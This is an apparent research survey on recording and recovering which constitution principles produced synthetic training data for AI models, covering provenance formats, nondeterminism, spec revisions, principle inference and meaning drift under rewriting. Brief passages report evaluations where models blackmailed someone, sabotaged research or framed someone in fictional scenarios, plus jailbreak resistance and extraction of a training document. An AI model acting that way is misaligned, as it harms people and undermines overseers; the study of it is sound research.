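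None of the six relations covers one text rewritten from another, which is a serious omission for a constitution pipeline. The list also has no separate field for the edition of a source document, because the scenarios were self-contained. The audit is unrelated to alignment and covers one private pipeline, examined by its own owners. It is good evidence that people who care about provenance can still lose it, but weaker evidence that these fields are enough, since Chang and Zhu did not test the list on a pipeline that had kept everything.

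### What existing formats and tools supply

A developer can record all this using the existing provenance standard that Moreau and Missier edited, which describes any history in terms of entities, activities and agents. Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, summarises an activity as something that happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities, and an agent as something that is responsible for an activity or for an entity's existence. In the church example, the principle, the topic, the first reply and the rewrite are entities, each run of a model is an activity, and the developer is an agent.

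In the standard's terms, a stored prompt is enough to record that the rewriting run *used* P-07 and *generated* W-118, but not that W-118 *was derived from* P-07, because the principle may have had no effect on the model's output. A developer who records only "used" and "generated" until someone has tested the principle's effect avoids claiming a causal link by accident.

The standard also covers what Chang and Zhu's list leaves out. *The PROV Data Model*, part of the documentation for prov, a Python library for writing such records, includes revision and quotation as special kinds of derivation. The rewrite is a revision of the first reply. A training document that repeats a sentence of the constitution word for word contains a quotation from it.

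Croissant is a format for describing whole datasets, from the industry consortium MLCommons. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), for version 1.1, recommends the same W3C vocabulary for provenance and allows it to be attached to a dataset, a file, a column or a single value. One of its examples links every label in a set of images to the person who wrote it. A developer could link every reply to a principle and document version in the same way. Another example attributes a whole column of labels to a software agent called "SyntheticDataGenerator-v1.2" and an "Automated Labeling Process". Someone tracing a principle would learn very little from that record, although it is valid Croissant.

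Croissant also has version numbers for datasets and checksums (hashes) for files. The checksums matter more for a manifest because two training runs could use "version 1.0.0" of a growing dataset and read different examples. For such datasets, MLCommons recommends keeping the version number the same when the only change is added data. MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, but that figure is for the whole format, not the provenance features added in version 1.1.

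Formats like these describe a history that other software has to record. A generation tool can record it because it builds the prompts. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software from Nvidia that treats a synthetic dataset as a table. The user defines each column, and a column's prompt can refer to other columns by name. If a developer put principles in one column and wrote "follow this rule: {{ principle }}" in the prompt for a reply column, the software would detect the dependency and wait for the principle before generating the reply. The link between them would then come from the prompt the model received, so nobody would have to add a tag afterwards.

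The software can also keep the messages exchanged with a model, the intermediate columns and the rejected records, along with the checks each one failed. In one project that paired plain-language requests with database queries, Nvidia rejected about 68% of the 300,000 candidates it generated. A developer who keeps only the accepted records can't tell whether a principle has few examples because the model wrote few or because a filter removed them.

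When a user publishes a dataset, the tool uploads a configuration file that lets others inspect and rerun the design. The history of each example is therefore split between its row and this file. A sample row that Greco and colleagues print contains a validity flag, a relevance score and a list of the columns that count as provenance, but no model or prompt version, which belong in the configuration file. Anyone who copies rows into another dataset has to include that file, or at least a reference to it.

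Model names can still be ambiguous. Columns refer to models by an alias, such as "judge", and a user can point the alias at a different service without changing the prompts. The configuration shows which model identifier the alias stood for, but an undated identifier leaves the same gap that Chang and Zhu found. Greco and colleagues recommend recording model versions "where available", which implies that some providers don't supply them.

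A developer can express a principle in any of these three, but none was designed for constitutions, so the developer has to decide what counts as one principle and how to number its versions.

### Why a full record may not reproduce an example

Even with every field filled in, a developer usually can't run the pipeline again and get the same conversation. Greco and colleagues aim for an "auditable recipe" rather than exact reproduction, because outside models and tools can change while the configuration stays the same.

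Even an unchanged model can produce different outputs from the same prompt. This can happen even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token and so should always write the same text. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts. All the outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 cases and "New York City" in eight.

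The most common text appeared 78 times. If a developer had saved one of these texts as a training example, a new run would have had at most about an 8% chance of matching it exactly.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, but subtracting the huge number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch's size. Other traffic on the server therefore slightly changes the model's calculations. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards.

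The researchers fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. SGLang also accepts a random seed with each request, so that outputs can be reproduced at temperatures above zero. Data pipelines need this because they rely on some randomness for variety.

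These fixes work only for developers who run the model themselves, because API users can't control how the provider batches requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also alter responses, even when the model always takes the most probable token. A developer who wants exact repeats should therefore also record the hardware and the inference software.

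The problem grows with the number of stages. If a rerun produces a slightly different question about the church, the reply and rewrite will start from different text. Saving every parent item lets a developer avoid this by rerunning only the rewrite from the stored reply.

Nobody needs to regenerate an example to confirm that its text is intact, since the hash does that. The main reason to run a model again is to test for a causal link. That test requires the same model, but it doesn't require exact repeats if it uses many samples, because small random differences average out.

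That makes retired models the more serious obstacle. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT in February 2026 and the GPT-5.1 models in March. It left the API unchanged when it announced the February retirements. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, lists a Microsoft schedule under which standard deployments of GPT-4o on Azure would retire on 31 March 2026, with automatic upgrades starting on 9 March. Automatic upgrades are especially awkward for tracing because a pipeline can keep working while a different model writes the examples.

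Once the original model is gone, a developer can only run the comparison on its successor, which shows how the successor responds to the principle. Companies that train their own writing models can avoid this by keeping the old weights. Other developers could run the comparison on a sample of examples while the model is still available and save the results with the record.

### When the principles change

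If the document changes, even an accurate record can lead back to a rule that no longer applies. Suppose the developer in the church example revises three rules, each of which has produced 100 training examples.

| Rule | Version 1 | Version 2 | Effect on existing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-07, split | If the assistant does not know something, it should say so. | P-21: If the assistant has no information, it should say so. P-22: If it has partial information, it should offer a guess and label it as one. | Some fit P-21; others now break P-22 |
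| P-08, reworded | For medical questions, the assistant should recommend a doctor. | The assistant should recommend a doctor when symptoms could be serious. | Advice about chest pain still fits; sending someone to a doctor with a paper cut does not |
| P-09, deleted | The assistant should show its working before giving the result of a calculation. | – | Depends on why the developer deleted it |

The tags reduce the search to 300 examples, but they don't show which of those are stale. Examples tagged with the split rule are the hardest to sort. A conversation in which the user asks who won last night's pub quiz fits P-21, because the assistant can't have any information about it. The church conversation is stale. Its stored parent, R-118, includes the information that most English village churches are medieval, which the assistant should have given as a labelled guess under P-22. The rewrite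 removed that information, so the finished text seems to fit P-21 and gives little sign that the conversation is stale.

Rejected examples can become useful at the same time. The old filter might have rejected a conversation in which the assistant guessed at an answer and labelled the guess. If the developer kept that conversation, it could now serve as an example of P-22.

The developer needs to know why the rule was deleted. If newer models no longer need it, as with OpenAI's old advice about showing work, its examples are probably redundant but harmless. If the developer deleted it because it led to bad behaviour, its examples should be removed too. A change log entry with only the words "removed P-09" doesn't distinguish the two cases.

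Searching by tag also misses some stale examples. A conversation generated for a rule about politeness may happen to show the assistant withholding a reasonable guess, but its tag gives no reason to check it against P-22. When examples are written with the whole document in the prompt, too many look stale, because any edit makes their source out of date. Editing a single sentence would make all of Lowet and Kurzeja's stories look stale.

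Section titles are unreliable identifiers for principles because a title and the rule under it can change independently. In September 2025, OpenAI renamed the Model Spec's top level of authority from "Platform" to "Root" and moved it above "System", which had previously been equal to it. A search for "Root" would miss every example tagged "Platform". Renaming the tags would not be enough, because an example in which a system-level instruction prevailed over a platform-level one could also need replacing.

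The following month OpenAI extended its section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. A tag for that section therefore refers to narrower guidance on an example from September than on one from November. A developer counting such tags could conclude that the training data covered mania when none of it did.

Sections are often too large as well. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 test prompts for the Model Spec, each aimed at one of 225 specific points that they describe as load-bearing clauses. They expect to change the tests as the Spec changes. Rule numbers are more precise than section titles, but they shift when someone inserts a rule. They can also get into the training text. Khursheed and colleagues' document, for example, cites Rule 3 of its constitution, and if the rules were renumbered, a model trained on that document would learn the wrong number.

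A safer approach is to give each rule a permanent, arbitrary identifier, never reuse it, and number each wording separately. The change log can then record that P-21 and P-22 derive from P-07, that P-08 has a second wording, and that P-09 has ended. The W3C vocabulary already has relations for derivation, revision and invalidation. Marking which changes affect meaning also helps. OpenAI's updates of December 2025 and August 2026 both included minor edits for consistency or style, and a system that compared only hashes would flag an example as stale even if just a comma in its rule had changed. MLCommons recommends three-part version numbers for datasets, which separate major changes, minor changes and small fixes, and the same scheme would work for rules.

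OpenAI's current practice comes fairly close to this for the document as a whole. OpenAI dates each update, describes the main changes, and keeps the source text in a public code repository, where it has said it plans to publish new versions regularly. Anyone can compare two versions line by line. The update of 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", clarified how to handle false premises, and removed guidance meant for models that don't reason before answering. A developer outside OpenAI who had generated examples from the Spec could use the dated texts to work out which examples to check, but would have to match old clauses to new ones themselves.

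Anthropic identifies its constitution by date, which is 21 January 2026 on the web edition and "January 2026" in the PDF's footer. Two PDF editions from the same month would therefore have the same label. Anthropic calls the constitution a living document and promises to keep an up-to-date version on its website. That promise doesn't cover earlier versions, which someone tracing an old example would need.

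Publication dates are also unreliable because a company can train on a text before releasing it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training, and Anthropic published the constitution the following January. An example generated from the earlier text would predate every public edition, so its record would need to point to a saved copy of the text in the prompt.

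## Can the principle be recovered from the example alone?

Without a record of the prompt, a developer can still read an example and judge which principle it applies, or have a judge model do so for a whole dataset. These guesses are less likely to identify the principle that produced an example when several principles fit the same text.

### One dataset that fits two principles

The principle cannot be recovered from the cheese conversations that Li and colleagues used, because they fit both a spec about affordability and one about favouring American things. They also fit an assistant that follows no principle and just happens to like those cheeses.

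The two models in that experiment were copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and each moved towards the value in the documents it was trained on first. Over four training runs, models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations moved less. This comparison is needed because documents praising American things could make a model more pro-American by themselves. Showing that the documents changed what the model learned from the conversations requires a combined effect larger than the sum of the two separate effects.

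Baines and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on six open models. They scored how strongly each model showed a trait, *T*, and calculated

interaction = [*T*(documents and cheese) − *T*(cheese only)] − [*T*(documents only) − *T*(neither)]

Suppose the American documents raise a model's pro-America score from 0.30 to 0.40 without the cheese conversations, and from 0.30 to 0.55 with them. The interaction is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, so the documents have an extra effect through the conversations.

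Of the 12 results from six models and two specs, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were too close to zero to count. Llama had an interaction of +0.16 for America but −0.04 for affordability, which was not distinguishable from zero. Mistral Nemo showed the opposite pattern, with +0.20 for affordability and +0.01 for America. In three of the six models, the American documents produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. Their reproduction was approximate, because some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable, and they ran each condition only once. Their results give good reason to doubt that midtraining reliably steers models of this size, but they don't rule out the original result.

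The size of the documents' effect on a model doesn't matter for tracing, because whether a principle fits a dataset depends only on the principle and the dataset. Cream cheese would be both cheaper and more American than Brie even if the documents had no effect on any model.

Reading more examples sometimes helps. Suppose several independently written conversations all came from one principle, and each is 1.2 times as likely under a principle about honesty as under one about politeness. The ratios multiply, so 20 conversations shift even odds to 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1, in favour of honesty. But if each conversation is equally likely under both principles, the ratio is 1, and reading more of them doesn't change the odds.

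Baines and colleagues built a dataset with this property for their main experiments, set in an invented shipping world. A model assigns crews to trading runs, and it could be following either of two rules. One is to pick the cheapest crew, and the other is a charter that ranks crews by things like skill and time since their last job, but never mentions cost. A program generated 8,192 examples, adjusting the prices until both rules picked the same crew. When the rules disagreed, models that had first read about the charter followed it in 90% of cases, and models that had read about profit picked the cheapest crew in 92%.

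The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones where the rules disagreed and the assistant chose the cheapest crew. After this change, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time. A careful reader could also have told the rules apart, because all 8,192 examples fit the profit rule and 164 break the charter. But someone who checked a random sample of 50 would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none of the 164. A real dataset mixes examples from many principles, so the reader would also have to consider that those 164 had a different source.

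### Inferring principles from preferences

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried to recover principles that the reader doesn't know in advance. Constitutional AI uses written rules to label preference pairs. Their method starts with labelled pairs and looks for rules that would produce the labels:

1. A model reads one pair at a time, including which response won, and proposes rules that could explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite response.
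2. Software groups rules with similar wording.
3. It keeps one rule from each group at random.
4. A model applies each remaining rule to every pair and notes which response the rule favours, or that the rule doesn't apply.
5. The software drops rules that mispredict the labels or rarely apply. It ranks the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few, usually five.

The resulting list is tested by giving it to a model, which labels the pairs again. The aim is to find the list *c* of at most *n* rules that maximises agreement(*p*, *p*(*c*)), where *p* is the original set of labels and *p*(*c*) is the set the model produces with the list. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

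Findeis and colleagues made three small datasets, each from three known rules with ten pairs per rule. The first used arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The second preferred truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed those labels. They also used AlpacaEval, a dataset in which people chose the better of two responses without following any known list of rules, and a reversed copy of it. The table compares the labels a model gives when given the recovered rules with those it gives when simply asked to pick the better response.

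| Dataset | Model | Agreement without rules | Agreement with recovered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary preferences | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 92% |
| The same, reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |

The recovered rules helped a lot when the preferences were unusual. When the preferences were ordinary, the model did slightly better without them, so high agreement there is weak evidence that the rules are right. This is a problem for constitutions, because most of their principles describe behaviour that current models already favour. The scores in the first three rows are also inflated, because the researchers inferred and tested the rules on the same 30 pairs. For AlpacaEval, they used 65 pairs to find the rules and another 65 to test them.

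The recovered lists show that a rule can predict labels without being the one that produced them. All ten pairs about truthfulness asked for the capital of the United States. In the reversed dataset, one recovered rule therefore favoured wrong details about the US capital, which fits the data perfectly but is much narrower than the original rule. The length of a recovered list is also an unreliable guide to the number of original rules. Three rules produced the arbitrary preferences, but lists of three reached only 75% agreement, compared with 87% for lists of five and 90% for lists of ten.

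The paper describes the colour rule as preferring green to blue, but the best recovered list contains two rules favouring blue and none that mention green. If the labels had favoured green, that list should have failed on most of the ten colour pairs, limiting its agreement to about 67%, yet it reached 97%. More likely, the labels favoured blue and the paper's description has the rule backwards. If so, reading the examples recovered the preference correctly and revealed the error in the description.

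With human labels, there is no original list of rules to check against. Some of the lists recovered from AlpacaEval include a rule favouring responses that are "overly verbose and repetitive". The people who labelled the data probably didn't intend to reward repetition. They may have wanted detail, and detailed responses are often long. The wording also comes partly from the method, because one of the two prompts for proposing rules told the model that the annotator was looking for bad responses.

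Agreement also depends on which model uses the list. With the same lists, GPT-4o reached 66% on reversed AlpacaEval, while GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 39%. A low score can therefore result from either a wrong rule or a model that applies the list poorly. Findeis and colleagues make no causal claim for their method, and they warn that quite different lists may explain the same data equally well.

Asking people for their reasons can remove some of this ambiguity. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) proposes Grounded Constitutional AI, a method that draws principles from annotators' written explanations of their choices. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other is longer, names the two words it doesn't understand, and asks for context.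 The annotator preferred the longer response because the other seemed a little snarky and its request for English seemed dismissive. From the choice alone, a reader could easily have guessed that the annotator wanted more detail.

The example shows that a plausible guess can be wrong, but not how often. Bell and colleagues had 51 people compare a constitution made with their method to one made with the earlier method, and 41 personally preferred the new one. That survey measured which constitution people liked, not which came closer to the annotators' reasons. Half of the new constitution's principles also came from a separate survey about how AI should behave. Another group rated the principles one at a time and showed little preference for either source. Bell and colleagues think that inferring principles from preferences is inherently ambiguous, and claim only that written reasons reduce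 the ambiguity.

They also point out that people's preferences rarely reveal principles that models already follow. Both replies about the flurk were polite enough, so the choice between them can't show whether basic politeness was among the annotator's rules. Similarly, if a developer used a constitution to label a pair in which neither response was dangerous, the constitution's passages on danger would not affect the label.

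For generated data, the closest equivalent to an annotator's reason is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or picks a response, like the "internal thoughts" that Sun and colleagues deleted. A developer has to save that reasoning when the model produces it, because any explanation the model gives a year later is another guess.

### When several principles fit, or conflict

A developer who tags old data has one advantage over Findeis and colleagues, because the principles are already written down and the judge only has to choose among them. How well the judge can choose depends on how much the principles overlap.

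*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap between 185 principles from sources including an earlier Anthropic constitution, a public consultation and psychological research on values. For each principle, a small model, Llama-3-8B, read 1,800 conversations, each with two possible responses, and chose the response that better fit the principle. The researchers then linked principles that tended to lead to the same choices, which formed six groups. One group is about ethics, freedoms and rights, and another is about human safety and existential risk. The principles in a third group had so little in common that the researchers called it "diverse principles".

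Removing redundant principles and those that didn't consistently fit into one group left 14 of the 185. In a separate test, the researchers trained one model with all 58 principles from the Anthropic constitution and another with 15 selected in a similar way. The model trained with 15 was better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training (0.68 against 0.58), and about as good at refusing misuse (0.69 against 0.70).

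If two principles always favour the same response, they produce identical preference labels, and no judge can tell from the labels which one the developer used. Tagging each example with a group of principles would be more reliable but less useful, because a developer who rewords one principle needs the examples generated from it, and these groups contain about 30 principles on average.

The study may overstate the overlap, because a model as small as Llama-3-8B could miss distinctions that a stronger judge would notice. Principles that match on one set of conversations can also differ on another. Favouring affordability and favouring America look like the same principle in a dataset about cheese, but they would lead to different advice about a cheap imported car.

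Principles can also conflict, which Kyrychenko and colleagues regard as inevitable in any constitution. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing exactly what the user asks and giving sound business advice. To test how well judges agree about OpenAI's Model Spec, they then gave the whole document to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had each model decide whether each of 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with it.

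Claude flagged 48% of the responses as violations or unclear cases, o3 flagged 36% and Gemini 37%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. Judges who each flagged 40% of responses at random would agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of all responses. The average agreement was about 72%, which is 20 points above this chance level out of a possible 48. That proportion is Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, which Zhang and colleagues report as 0.42.

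The figure comes from requests designed to be difficult, so judges would probably agree more often about ordinary training data. However, the judges were deciding only whether a response followed the document, and identifying which of its many sections the response came from could well be harder.

The judges' explanations show that they can apply different sections to the same text. In one case, a user asks the assistant to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the assistant suggests sharing the original instead. Gemini found this acceptable, citing a passage that lets the assistant push back politely, as a conscientious employee would. Claude found a violation, citing an exception that allows the assistant to transform text the user supplies. If this were a training example, one judge would tag it as an application of the first passage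 and the other as a breach of the second, and both tags could be reasonable.

Some conflicts leave no response that satisfies every section. Zhang and colleagues describe risky requests that could have a legitimate research purpose. Refusing them breaks the instruction to assume good intentions, while answering them breaks the safety rules. A training example generated from either principle would look like a violation of the other. Pipelines that invent hard cases for each principle are likely to produce many such examples, and a judge who must give each one a single tag will often have no good answer.

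Conversely, very different texts can fit one principle equally well. All the OpenAI models refused when asked how to make a weapon for self-defence from household items. Only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, but the judges passed every response. If a developer had generated the more helpful refusals from a passage about offering alternatives, a judge who checked only for safety would miss that passage's influence.

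### What tagging after the fact can establish

A tag that a judge adds later can establish a content link, which for some purposes is more useful than knowing the source. A developer who wants to know whether the training data shows the assistant admitting ignorance should count every conversation in which it does, whichever principle produced it. Similarly, a developer who has changed a rule may want to find every example that now breaks it, whatever its source. The judge should be able to choose several tags, since principles overlap, or none. The record should mark the tags as "matched to" and name the judge and the document version it used.

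These tags are much weaker evidence of a recorded link. Suppose a developer generated 100 of a dataset's 10,000 conversations from the principle about admitting ignorance. A judge tags 90 of those 100 and 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 conversations. Only 90 of the 585 tagged conversations, or about 15%, came from the principle. The other 495 may all apply the principle, because assistants often admit ignorance without being told to. If they do, a more accurate judge would still tag them.

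A few texts contain better evidence of their source. A document that repeats an unusual sentence from a constitution almost certainly came from that constitution or from something that quoted it. A cited rule number is also evidence, though a model with the whole constitution in its prompt could cite a rule other than the one the pipeline assigned.

Reading can't establish a causal link either, because the model might have written the same conversation without the principle.

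Developers who have records for some of their data can measure how far to trust a judge on the rest by hiding the recorded tags, asking the judge to restore them, and counting the errors. The advice conversations by Lowet and Kurzeja would suit this test, because each has one known source among 39 sections of Claude's constitution. A judge picking sections at random would be right about 2.6% of the time. Findeis and colleagues' synthetic datasets are a much easier version of the task, with three rules on unrelated subjects. The error rate from such a test would apply only to data from the same pipeline, since another pipeline might generate examples from principles that are harder to tell apart.

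## Does the link survive rewriting?

Many pipelines have a model rewrite its own first draft, and the new version usually keeps the draft's principle tag. The tag still correctly identifies the principle that was in the prompt when the model wrote the draft. However, the finished text may no longer apply that principle, depending on the rewriter and especially on its prompt.

The invented church conversation is tagged with the principle about admitting ignorance. A rewriter given only a style guide that favours direct answers might change the assistant's reply to "It's medieval, and the parish office can give you the exact date", which breaks the principle even though the tag stays the same. A rewriter with a different section in its prompt, about being helpful, might keep the admission and add four paragraphs on dating a church from its windows. The principle would still apply, but most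 readers would take the result as an example of helpfulness. If the rewriter is given the whole constitution, any part of it could have caused a change.

### What the rewriter has in its prompt

Kutasov and colleagues used all three kinds of rewriter in one project. Their guidance for rewriting prompts covers style and realism, with no mention of the constitution. Under this guidance, user messages should be less tidy and give less background, and scenarios should be ones the answering model won't reject as unbelievable. Edits like these can change which principle a scenario tests. For example, if a draft tests restraint by giving the assistant enormous power, the easiest way to make the draft believable is to remove that power.

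For the final rewrite of the "difficult advice" conversations, however, Claude had the relevant section of the constitution in its prompt. To find out which steps mattered, the researchers left out one step at a time, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the result, and measured how often it misbehaved in fictional scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The rate was 22% before this training and about 1% after training with the complete pipeline. Without the rewrite of the prompts it was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite of the responses it was 19%.

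Principle tags would not reveal this difference. In the version without the final rewrite, every conversation still started from a principle, and the model that answered still had part of the constitution in its system prompt. Both datasets could therefore have the same accurate tags, although one nearly eliminated the misbehaviour and the other barely reduced it. To know what a tag stands for, a developer needs the rewriter's prompt as much as the principle the example started from.

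The experiment removed the whole rewriting step, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the section of the constitution and how much from giving Claude a chance to revise. A third dataset, in which Claude rewrote the responses without the section, would separate the two effects. A developer who had stored the first drafts could try this on a few hundred conversations. This test may become harder to run, because Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could merge some of these steps, perhaps including the response and its rewrite, which would leave no draft to compare with the finished text.

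When rewriting midtraining documents, Claude had the whole constitution and instructions to make sure that each document didn't violate any part of it, so a passage on safety could change a document drafted about honesty. Claude was also told to list the problems with each draft before rewriting it, or to copy the draft unchanged if it was already good. Those lists would be worth keeping because, although they are only the model's stated reasons, they could point to parts of the constitution that the tag doesn't mention.

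### A pipeline that checks for the assigned principle

Baines and colleagues also tested whether each rewritten document still covered its intended rule. Their documents describe Dispatch, the invented shipping world from their main experiments. They divided its charter into 12 topics. Seven are rules that can determine which crew is chosen, such as the rule that a crew's skill must at least equal the difficulty of the run. One covers the case in which no crew qualifies, and four concern the procedure as a whole. Each topic has two variants, one working through a case and one describing the practice in general terms, for a total of 24 rule components. The rival rule, to pick the cheapest crew, has 16 components.

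The researchers combined 36 settings, such as incident investigation, with 68 types of document, such as logbooks and press releases. Two documents for each combination make a block of 4,896, and each document has one assigned component. The pipeline then had four stages:

1. A planner, GPT-5.6 Terra, proposed a title, an audience and a one-sentence summary.
2. One of several models wrote the document, with the full text of the charter and the assigned component in its prompt.
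3. The same model criticised the draft and rewrote it from scratch, again with the charter and the component.
4. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the rewritten document.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the first stage. According to the description, the planner's only information about either rule was a 52-word background text, so that it couldn't favour one of them. But the planner prompt printed in the same appendix includes the assigned component and the clerks' objective of applying the charter exactly. If the researchers used that prompt, the component also influenced the titles and summaries. Someone tracing a document would need the stored prompts to know which account is correct.

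The rewriting stage is well designed for preserving the link, because the model had the assigned component in its context. But the model was prompted to critique silently, so the pipeline produced no list of problems like the one in Kutasov and colleagues' project.

The judge answered five yes-or-no questions about each document:

- Does it state the rule correctly?
- Does it cover the assigned component?
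- Is any worked reasoning correct?
- Does it avoid inventing other grounds for choosing a crew?
- Does it read as a natural, standalone document?

Baines and colleagues kept a document only if it passed all five checks. In the first 12 blocks, which contained matched documents about the charter and the profit rule, 94,733 of 117,501 documents passed (80.6%). In 36 later blocks about the charter alone, 134,238 of 176,256 passed (76.2%).

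These figures give only an upper limit on how many documents had lost their component, because they pool the failures from all five questions and apparently those from automatic checks for things like length and near-duplicates. By the judge's count, the share of documents in the first blocks that failed to cover their component could be anywhere from almost none to 19%. The judge scored only the rewritten versions, so the figures don't show whether rewriting removed components or restored them.

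The lower rate in the later blocks is also hard to interpret. The researchers had changed the mix of writing models by then, but the charter may also be harder to write about. If charter documents had passed at 76.2% in the first blocks too, a pass rate of about 85% for the profit documents would explain the whole difference.

A document that covers its assigned component may also cover several others. For example, one published social media post by a fictional auditor was assigned the component that the listed tests are the entire rule, but it names all seven rules for choosing a crew to make that point. The order of the rules makes some overlap unavoidable. The charter compares crews by runs this year, then days since their last run, then deferrals, then registry rank. The writing prompt requires a worked example about one of these tie-breaks to have every earlier comparison end in a tie,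 so a worked example about registry rank must also compare deferrals. A developer who removed every document tagged with deferrals would still leave many that demonstrate the deferrals rule.

If the tags were lost, a text search could not restore them. The pipeline deleted any document that repeated 12 consecutive words from the charter or ten from its assigned component, and the writing models were told to make the point in their own words. This probably improves the training data, but it removes the quotations that could have linked a document to its source. A judge could still read the documents and assign components, though it would have trouble with ones like the auditor's post.

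### How meaning drifts over repeated rewriting

Researchers have studied rewriting more generally with a version of the game of telephone, in which a model rewrites a text, then rewrites the result, and so on. The underlying theory, which comes from research on people, is that content drifts towards what learners already expect when each one sees only the previous learner's output (summarised in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, 2026). *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) found similar tendencies in language models. Biases too small to notice in a single output can build up over a chain of rewrites and pull texts towards a common level of, for example, positivity or difficulty.

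If the same holds for training examples, a model that rewrites them without seeing the principle will pull them towards its usual behaviour. Traces of principles that require unusual behaviour would fade first. A principle that models already follow would seem to survive, but only because the model would have written that way anyway.

Long chains of rewriting can change a text beyond recognition. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small open models translate news stories into another language and back 100 times. One story was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his lorry and wrecked a car. After 100 round trips through Thai, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation for colliding with a rock. When models rephrased texts in English instead, the text drifted faster in chains that mixed models than in chains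 that used any one of them alone. This may be a concern for pipelines that draft with one model and rewrite with another, though the models tested had only seven to nine billion parameters and the rephrasing test used 30 articles.

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for most models, similarity to the original text drops at first and then stays about the same over successive paraphrases. Training examples rarely go through more than a few rewrites, so the initial drop matters more than the later stability. Because a principle may depend on a single word, similarity scores can miss small changes that matter.

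In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether paraphrasing changes how certain a claim sounds. They asked five models to paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then had another model compare the certainty of each original with that of its paraphrase. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases of scientific sentences changed the level of certainty. Most models increased certainty more often than they reduced it. In one case, a report suggested lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

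Most of the change in the scientific sentences came with the first paraphrase, but in the radiology sentences it kept growing after that. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Larger models also had the problem, though some had it less.

This drift is particularly bad for principles about honesty. The principle that the assistant should label its guesses is visible in the text only through words like "probably" and "I think". If a rewriter drops those words to make the reply smoother, the example teaches the opposite of the principle it is tagged with.

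Narrow tags are probably less likely to survive rewriting than broad ones. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) tested how useful clinical notes remained after a model rephrased them up to five times. Predictions of whether a patient would return to hospital, which need one yes-or-no label, stayed about as good. The assignment of detailed diagnostic codes got steadily worse because the rephrased notes lacked fine details. By analogy, a rewritten conversation may still be recognisably about honesty after it has stopped showing the particular rule on guesses.

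Rewriting can also make examples from different principles more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared human revisions of essays with revisions by GPT-5 mini. The model changed the meaning more than people did, and its changes mostly went in the same direction, even when it was told to make minimal edits.

A reviewer who judges only the finished text's quality may not notice any of this. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either original texts or versions that models had passed along 100 times. Those who read the retold versions found them more polished and credible, even though these versions had lost facts and points of view. So a high quality score is little evidence that a tag is still true.

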